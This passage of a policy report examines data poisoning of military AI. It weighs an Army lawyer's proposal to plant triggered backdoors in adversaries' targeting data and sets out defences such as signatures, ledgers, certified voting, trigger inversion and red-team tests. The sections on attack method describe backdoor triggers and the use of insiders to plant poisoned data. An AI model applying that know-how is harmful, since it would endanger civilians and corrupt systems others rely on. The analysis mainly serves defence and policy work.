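Conti wants US agencies to corrupt the data that countries such as China and Russia use to train reconnaissance and targeting systems, so that enemy drones might misidentify American vehicles. He considers recruiting an engineer the most effective way to gain access, though also the hardest and riskiest. He favours backdoors that activate only under particular conditions, and small distortions that accumulate slowly. An enemy that discovered the attack might still lose confidence in its software and return to slower human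 decisions.

Conti's legal argument starts with Title 50 of the US Code, which allows covert action to influence military conditions abroad if the president approves it in a formal finding and Congress is notified. He argues that this authority covers poisoning, even in peacetime. The armed forces could supply technical help, as they supplied much of the force for the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden.

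The law of armed conflict generally does not bind such an operation in peacetime, but Conti would apply three of its principles anyway, as policy. Distinction would limit the targets to military systems. Proportionality would require triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Military necessity would require a concrete advantage, which he describes modestly as a statistical increase in the enemy's mistakes.

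Even with domestic approval, breaking into a foreign laboratory may violate the host country's sovereignty, a question Conti does not discuss. It is also unclear when deceiving a machine legally counts as an "attack", the subject of *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack*, a journal article on countermeasures against military AI. The classification matters because the rule of proportionality formally applies to attacks. Many lawyers would count an operation without explosives as an attack if its planners could expect it to kill people.

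The choice of disguise also affects whether a backdoor is lawful. The law permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, but it prohibits killing or capturing enemies by falsely leading them to believe that someone has protected status, for example as a civilian. A backdoor that makes a tank look like a military truck is probably a ruse, but one that makes it look like a school bus is much harder to defend, although lawyers could argue about whether deceiving software counts as leading an enemy to believe something.

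### Civilians, shared data and loss of control

The most serious objection to poisoning an enemy's data is that the enemy's weapons may then hit the wrong people. Conti acknowledges this danger and that the enemy would probably blame the United States. But he also counts "misfires" among the benefits of making an enemy's systems unreliable, and a misfire near a town can kill the civilians his proportionality test is meant to protect. In the Dutch experiment, poisoned detectors labelled other vehicles, possibly including civilian cars, as military trucks even without the trigger.

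A precise backdoor could also endanger civilians if the enemy discovers it. An army that learns its drones mistake tanks for buses might start shooting at buses. Conti could reply that unpoisoned weapons hit civilians too, and that a weaker enemy may fire less often. That may be true in some wars, but planners would have to predict years ahead whether it would be true in theirs, for a system they cannot observe.

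Conti does not address the risk that poisoned data spreads through shared datasets. An attacker who plants it in a public collection of vehicle pictures cannot choose who downloads it. An ally, a company that makes driver-assistance software, or the US military might train on the same pictures. Conti himself describes the US military as particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. Getting an agent to alter a closed military dataset would contain the spread much better, but it would also undercut his claim that poisoning is cheap and scalable, because recruiting an engineer inside a Chinese weapons laboratory is expensive and hard to do at scale.

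Even then, the attacker cannot easily control the poisoned model. The target may copy it into other products or sell it to another government, and the attacker cannot recall it. A backdoor planted three years earlier will work whenever its trigger appears, and a commander cannot call it off as they could an air strike when a school bus appears. The target might also find the trigger and study it, or use the same method in return. Conti expects rivals to develop such attacks whatever the United States does, and treats this as a reason to prepare both attack and defence. It is a good reason to prepare defences but not attacks, because poisoning a rival's model does not protect one's own.

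### What is publicly known about real attacks

No one has publicly confirmed a case of poisoning in a military AI system in service. DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, goes further and says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". That statement covers only demonstrations, however, and DARPA would not disclose a secret operation by or against the United States on a public web page. The open research uses improvised datasets like the Dutch one, or simulated data, as in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps master's thesis that compares poisoning with altered inputs.

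Both sides would have reasons to keep a real attack secret. The attacker would want the poison to keep working, and the victim would not want to reveal which system had failed or how much it had found out. A government that carried out the kind of covert action Conti proposes would, by definition, not intend to acknowledge it.

The lack of public reports is therefore only weak evidence that no attack has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has poisoned a fielded system, and that such an attack would become public only 5% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 30% to about 29%. If attacks became public 80% of the time, hearing nothing should lower it to about 8%. These figures are invented, but secrecy makes silence less informative whatever the starting estimate. Silence is no reason to raise the estimate either, because it is also what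 one would expect if nobody had tried.

A military whose training data has been poisoned might not know it. If a drone mistakes a tank for a truck, the cause may be smoke, or too few pictures of that tank in the training data. To tell poisoning from an ordinary mistake, investigators would need the training images, the labels and the model, and some of those may have been held by a contractor who did not keep them.

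## Defences proposed for government and military systems

An agency can make such an investigation possible by demanding the images, labels and records when it buys the data. Much of the official advice on data poisoning is about this sort of record-keeping. The main document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of the UK, Australia and New Zealand.

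Suppose a defence agency buys 20,000 labelled drone pictures to train a brigade's vehicle detector. One of the supplier's labellers, bribed by the enemy, has added 20 pictures of tanks, each with a small coloured square, and labelled them as trucks. The agency has several chances to find these pictures, or at least limit the damage, between signing the contract and retiring the data.

### Buying the data

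The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring suppliers of data or models to certify formally that these are free from known compromised data. A supplier who did not know that its data had been compromised could honestly sign such a certificate, so it mostly gives the buyer a better claim against the supplier if the problem is discovered later.

The agency could go further by writing contract terms that require the supplier to name every firm that handled the pictures, keep the originals and admit inspectors. Congress has told the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies to write model contract terms covering rights to AI datasets, according to *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale's guide to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law. Without such rights, an agency may be able to run a detector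 but not examine the pictures used to build it.

Inspectors can also check labels by hand. They would need to check about 2,800 of the 20,000 pictures, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 planted ones. At a minute each, that takes about 47 hours, which seems reasonable for software that will help choose targets. If there were 200 planted pictures, about 300 checks would be enough. But an inspector who finds a single tank labelled as a truck may assume the error was accidental, correct it and move on.

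### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The agency can therefore hash each picture on arrival and compare the result with the supplier's hash.

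This fails if the hash travels with the file, because an intruder who swaps the picture can swap the hash too. A digital signature closes that hole. The supplier keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A toy version of RSA, a well-known signature method, shows how the two work together:

1. The supplier's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7.
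2. A picture's hash is 5. The supplier multiplies seven 5s together, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. This is the signature.
3. The agency multiplies three 14s together, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5. That matches the hash of the picture it received, so the check succeeds.
4. If an intruder has altered the picture and its hash is now 6, the check fails, because the signature still gives 5. The intruder would need to supply the signature 30 instead, and normally only someone with the private key can work that out.

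With numbers this small, anyone could find the private key by trial and error, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. A powerful enough quantum computer could break even those, so the NSA recommends newer signature standards designed to resist one. In practice, the supplier would sign a single list of the hashes of all the pictures and labels. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who holds which key, would confirm that the key belongs to the supplier.

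The signature reveals if an intruder changes a picture after the supplier has signed, but it does not detect the bribed labeller's 20 false labels. They were there when the supplier signed, so every hash matches. The false article about the market could also carry a valid signature, which would prove only that the propagandists' website published it and that nobody had changed it since.

Content credentials are signed records of where a picture or video came from and how people edited it. In its advice on them, the NSA acknowledges that they can't establish on their own whether the content is true. For example, a ministry can lie in an authentic press release.

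Hershkovitz likewise points out that cryptographic checks assume a trustworthy source. If the source is trustworthy, they are much more dependable than any statistical filter, since an altered file fails the check however ordinary it looks. The NSA tells users of web datasets to discard any file whose hash has changed, but Carlini and colleagues found that this would discard many harmless images from live websites. A purchased dataset avoids the problem because the supplier delivers the files directly.

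### Keeping a record of changes

Once the pictures are in storage, the agency needs to know who has changed them. The NSA recommends an append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not remove them. One way to enforce this is for each entry to include the previous entry's hash, so that anyone who altered an old entry would have to rewrite all the later ones. If an engineer crops a picture, the cropped version becomes a new entry, signed by the engineer. The software checks the database's certificate before every training run, and the NSA advises stopping the run and auditing the whole database if the check fails.

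Access controls limit who can make changes. A sensible rule for the detector would be that nobody can approve their own change to a label, so an enemy would have to recruit two people.

If the ledger covers work done inside the supplier's firm, it shows who labelled the 20 pictures, though it can't show that the labels are false. Once the agency finds one false label, it can pull out everything that labeller worked on, perhaps 600 pictures, instead of rechecking all 20,000. Provenance is probably more useful for this kind of clean-up than for detecting an attack.

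Hershkovitz adds that provenance systems for large, busy collections generate enormous amounts of extra data, and that permanent ledgers can conflict with privacy laws that require deletion. An agency could delete a picture and keep only its hash and a record of the deletion, but it could not then re-examine the picture if suspicions arose later.

### Screening before training

The NSA advises agencies to run anomaly detection and other data cleaning before each round of training, including any round that uses new user feedback. Such filters have a mixed record. Hershkovitz is most worried about "clean-label" poison, in which the attacker subtly alters a picture but leaves its label correct, so that neither a filter nor a careful inspector detects the change. Strict filters also remove rare but genuine examples, which might be the only five pictures a brigade has of a new enemy tank.

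The NSA also recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" the poison, provided there are few poisoned examples. This may help against a false claim that the clean data contradicts, but the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that it protects poorly against a backdoor.

For data from web crawls, the NSA suggests relying on consensus, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if many websites show the picture with that caption. That would stop someone who controls one website, but would be weak against the Pravda network or widely copied state media text.

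### Certified defences

A certified defence mathematically guarantees that a limited amount of poisoned data can't change a particular answer. One version trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote among their answers. A retrieval system can similarly answer from each document separately.

The agency could use each picture's hash to sort its 20,000 pictures into 100 groups of about 200, and train one detector on each group. A planted picture then affects only one detector, so, as with planted documents, the right answer is safe as long as its lead in votes is more than twice the number of planted pictures.

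Suppose that 75 detectors trained on the clean groups would call a vehicle a tank and 25 would call it a truck. The lead is 50 votes, so the result is guaranteed against up to 24 planted pictures, which covers the labeller's 20. If the vehicle were half hidden by trees and the clean vote were 60 to 40, the lead would be only 20 votes, and the guarantee would cover at most nine planted pictures.

The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how many pictures the enemy has planted, and the agency can't know that number. It doesn't cover poisoning on the scale of the Dutch experiment, where 20–40% of the images were poisoned. The vote can also be wrong even when the guarantee holds, because the guarantee means only that the planted pictures haven't changed the result.

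Each detector will make more mistakes because it has learned from 200 pictures instead of 20,000. Ten groups of 2,000 would give better detectors, but the lead could never exceed ten votes, and the guarantee would cover at most four planted pictures. The drone or its ground station also has to run all the detectors. For a large language model, the method would mean training a hundred models, each on a hundredth of the web, which no agency is likely to pay for.

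Hershkovitz describes other certified methods that change the training process so that no single example can have much influence. He considers them resource-intensive, hard to apply to large modern networks and mostly limited to narrow attacks such as changed labels. He also warns that attackers can design poison that works on many kinds of model. Such poison alone doesn't break the guarantee when the pictures are split into separate groups, because the attacker still has to get a poisoned picture into each group.

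### Testing the finished detector

Testers can look for a backdoor even if they have never seen the training data. In one method, trigger inversion, they work backwards from the detector's behaviour:

1. They collect correctly labelled pictures of several kinds of vehicle.
2. For each category, they search for the smallest change that makes the detector put every picture in that category.
3. They compare the changes. If it takes a drastic alteration to turn everything into a car but only a small square to turn everything into a truck, the detector probably has a backdoor.

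Another tool, STRIP, works while the detector is in use. It alters each incoming picture, for example by blending it with unrelated ones, and checks whether the detector's answer changes. With an ordinary picture of a tank, the detector soon stops recognising the tank. If the answer remains "truck" whatever is blended in, something in the picture is overriding everything else.

Trigger inversion needs a lot of computation and assumes the trigger is small and always looks the same. According to Hershkovitz, many of the best detection methods do only slightly better than chance when less than 1% of the training data is poisoned, and the labeller's share is 0.1%.

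A red team like the one in DARPA's SABER programme can measure the agency's chances of noticing planted pictures more directly, by adding its own harmless ones to a copy of the dataset and seeing whether anyone notices, at which stage and after how long.

### Monitoring, rollback and retirement

The NSA offers a rule of thumb for telling an attack from data drift, which occurs when the world changes and a model's training data goes out of date. Drift is the more likely cause if performance declines slowly, and an attack is more likely if it changes abruptly. The rule can help when an intruder tampers with a working system, but not with the backdoor planted by the 20 pictures, because the detector has had it from the start and will perform normally until the enemy paints the square on its tanks. The US Army lawyer who proposed poisoning enemies' data recommended distortions that accumulate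 slowly, which would look like drift under this rule. A sudden natural change, such as the first snow of winter, could also look like an attack.

If the brigade reports that the detector has missed a column of tanks, the agency can return to an earlier version, as Cox recommends. That works only if the earlier version predates the 20 pictures, and the ledger should show whether it does. Hershkovitz considers full retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy. Pruning the parts of the network that seem to produce the backdoor is quicker than retraining, but too much pruning makes the detector worse at its normal work.

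The NSA advises agencies to securely erase drives that held a dataset before reusing or discarding them, for example by overwriting the data. This protects secrets but may destroy evidence that the data was poisoned. A detector can stay in service for years after its training data has been erased, and any backdoor in it may not appear until there is a war. It would be sensible to keep an encrypted copy of the data and the ledger until the agency has retired every model trained on that data.

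### Official advice and binding law

The NSA's recommendations are not compulsory in themselves. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), only encourages federal agencies and defence companies to review them. Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks is also voluntary guidance, according to NIST. When NIST published an earlier edition, it warned that developers had no foolproof defence against attacks such as poisoning.

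The binding US rules are in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address prompt injection, model tampering, supply-chain attacks and several other threats. The list doesn't name data poisoning, though an attack on a data supplier would presumably count as a supply-chain attack. The Pentagon also had to report to Congress by 31 August on its AI security practices and the gaps in them. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public as of November 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon met its deadlines.

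The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) names data poisoning and orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, including the data used in development. The Pentagon must then change the defence procurement rules to make contractors follow the framework. According to *CMMC for AI?*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the framework will also become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an existing scheme for assessing defence contractors. Congress set a deadline for a progress report but not for the framework. Contractors have no new obligations under this section until the Pentagon changes the procurement rules.

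A third provision, Section 1533, creates a team to write mandatory assessment rules for the Pentagon's AI models, as ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* explains. ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned for the procurement framework, claims that the framework gives sellers an incentive to build in security, but this is still a prediction.

The next NDAA may help agencies to learn from failures. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The programme includes protected disclosures, but its other details are vague, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). S. 4656, a bill before the U.S. Congress, lists poisoning alongside supply-chain compromises, apparently as incidents to report. The full House has passed its version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia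 Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text. A reporting programme could produce the first systematic record of poisoned military AI if operators can tell poisoning from an ordinary failure.

Other governments have mostly set general rules. The UK published a voluntary code of practice on AI security in January 2025, which asks developers to release hashes of model components so that buyers can verify them. A separate Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, binds the ministry's own staff. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to include measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The requirement could therefore cover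 a border agency's risk-scoring software but not an army's vehicle detector. NATO's AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits members to principles such as reliability and traceability, but it isn't a technical standard that suppliers' systems can be tested against.

### Planning for poison that gets through

Hershkovitz recommends that governments require provenance from the moment someone creates a dataset, and treat public datasets and model repositories as places that an enemy will attack. He doubts that any combination of controls can keep out all poisoned data, so he also wants the people responsible for a mission to assume that some poisoning will succeed. They should know how much confidence their data deserves and what to do when that confidence fails, and they should practise making decisions in war games with AI output that is plausible but unreliable.

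Layering defences is reasonable because an attack has to get past every layer. If an inspector, a filter and a monitor each missed 30% of attacks independently, all three together would miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But they probably aren't independent. A planted picture that looks ordinary may get past all of them for the same reason, and in that case three layers are little better than one.

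In a rehearsal based on the bridge, the organisers could secretly falsify ten of 40 assessments from the planning software and give all 40 to a brigade's staff. They should count both how often the staff follow false assessments and how often they reject sound ones. Otherwise, a staff that has learned to distrust the software will seem to have done well. In the invented figures below, every false assessment followed and every sound one rejected counts as a mistake.

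| | Follows false assessments | Follows sound ones | Mistakes in the rehearsal (10 of 40 false) | Mistakes in real use (10 of 1,000 false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting staff | 90% | 100% | 9 | 9 |
| Suspicious staff | 40% | 80% | 10 | 202 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the suspicious staff do better only when more than about 29% of the software's assessments are false. A commander may well think that losing the bridge is worse than sending a company to the wrong ford, which would lower that threshold. But general suspicion still does harm by leading staff to reject true assessments. A rehearsal should teach people which assessments would be disastrous if wrong and how to check those independently, for example by sending an engineer to look at the bridge.

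Hershkovitz also warns that if commanders can't tell whether the software reflects reality, they slow down, and the enemy gains the initiative without having to fool anyone. An enemy might achieve some of this by spreading a rumour that it had poisoned the system. He lists people's reactions to suspected poisoning among the subjects that need more research, so the case for rehearsals is plausible but largely untested.

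Prevention works best on data that an agency buys, stores and labels itself. There it is fairly cheap, it protects every later user of the model, and Hershkovitz calls it the most effective point to intervene. It does much less for a commercial chatbot or a search of the open web, where others control the data. Preparing for bad output works in both cases, and it protects equally against poisoning, smoke on the battlefield and accidental programming errors. But it leaves the faulty model in place and uses up the time that the software was supposed to save. It also requires people and equipment that can do the job another way. For example, a brigade that relies on software for information about bridges still needs engineers who can assess them.

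### Cost and speed

All these controls take money and time, and the Pentagon's leaders are in a hurry. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a January 2026 memo declaring that "speed wins". The memo creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. The board could presumably waive an internal rule based on the NSA's advice. It couldn't waive Congress's order to write a security framework, but it is less clear whether the board could waive some of the framework's details.

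Congress is pursuing two competing goals, making AI secure and adopting it quickly. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The House committee's bill for 2027 combines incident reporting with a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

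The objection has some force. An army that spends two years verifying a detector may leave its soldiers using binoculars in the meantime, and they will make mistakes too. But some controls take far more work than others. A computer can hash 20,000 pictures in a few minutes at most, and a week of checking labels is a small part of a weapons programme. Training a hundred detectors or tracing every page in a web crawl takes much more. Congress wants the framework to be proportionate to the risk, which would allow an agency to check targeting software thoroughly and do very little checking of a tool that drafts leave forms.

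### Models that agencies cannot inspect

An agency can use hashes, ledgers and label checks only on data it has access to, and it usually can't access the data behind a commercial language model it licenses. The NSA wants the developers of such models to give assurances about their data and certify that it contained nothing known to be compromised. But it concedes that filtering data on the scale of the web is "a best-effort endeavor" for which it can't yet prescribe precise methods.

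The NSA is stricter about web-crawled data than about models trained on it. It recommends that organisations without the resources to check such data avoid using it for now. For models trained by others on such data, it suggests reviewing the developer's security claims, if possible. An agency could therefore reject a collection of web pages as too risky and then license a model trained on the same pages.

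Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* raises a longer-term problem with outsourcing, such as the US Army's licensing of the Maven system from the software company Palantir. Outsourcing gives the military less reason to build its own expertise, so it may lack the people to judge a supplier's assurances.

Governments could instead train their own models on data they have checked. This may be feasible for a small vehicle detector, though the Dutch researchers found that working without public data and models can be extremely slow. A government language model trained only on verified text would probably be much less capable than a commercial one, and analysts might quietly go back to using the commercial model.

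Agencies have some options short of a full inspection of the training data. A contract could let cleared inspectors search the developer's data for particular websites or passages without taking a copy. The agency can test the finished model with questions about claims that hostile states are known to promote, and can choose which documents the model retrieves. It could also put important questions to models from several companies, though agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it looks, since most were trained on Wikipedia and many of the same web pages. None of these measures is equivalent to a full inspection, so it makes sense to keep such models away from decisions that nobody can check in time.

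### Who decides which sources count

The NSA tells agencies to use only data from authoritative sources as far as possible, and to remove inaccurate information from training data. Few people would object to this when the data is pictures of tanks. But if the model summarises the news, an official has to decide which newspapers are authoritative and which claims are inaccurate, and governments have an interest in those decisions.

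An official list of approved sources could lead a government to poison its own system without anyone intending to deceive it. Suppose the list includes the ministry's own statements but leaves out a newspaper that often criticises the ministry. The ministry announces that a strike destroyed an ammunition depot, but the newspaper correctly reports that it hit an empty warehouse. The analysts' software processes only the announcement, so it counts the depot as destroyed, and the next plan relies on an enemy shortage that doesn't exist.

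The NSA's security guidance touches on politics in its section on statistical bias, which cites a presidential order that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Statisticians can measure bias in a sample, but people will disagree about what counts as a social agenda, and an administration could use such wording to exclude sources it dislikes. The guidance does not show anyone doing this.

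Refusing to make any list also favours some sources over others. A model trained on whatever is available will learn more from governments that publish in bulk and from publishers that don't block crawlers. Staff at AI companies also already choose what to filter, usually without publishing those choices.

Several rules would reduce the danger. An agency could list sources for their conduct, such as hiding their owners or imitating real newspapers, rather than for their opinions. It could publish the list with reasons, hear appeals and have a body outside the ministry review it. It may have to keep some entries secret to protect its own intelligence sources, and outsiders couldn't check those entries. It could also confine the list to its own systems, so that an intelligence service doesn't decide what a public chatbot may read.

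Labelling unreliable sources is often better than excluding them. Intelligence analysts have to read enemy propaganda, because it shows what the enemy wants people to believe and sometimes contains facts. If a system keeps the false article about the market and labels it with its publisher and the date it first appeared, an analyst can see that the whole story goes back to one website. The ledger that traces a planted picture to a labeller can also trace a planted claim to its source, without anyone having to decide in advance which newspapers tell the truth.
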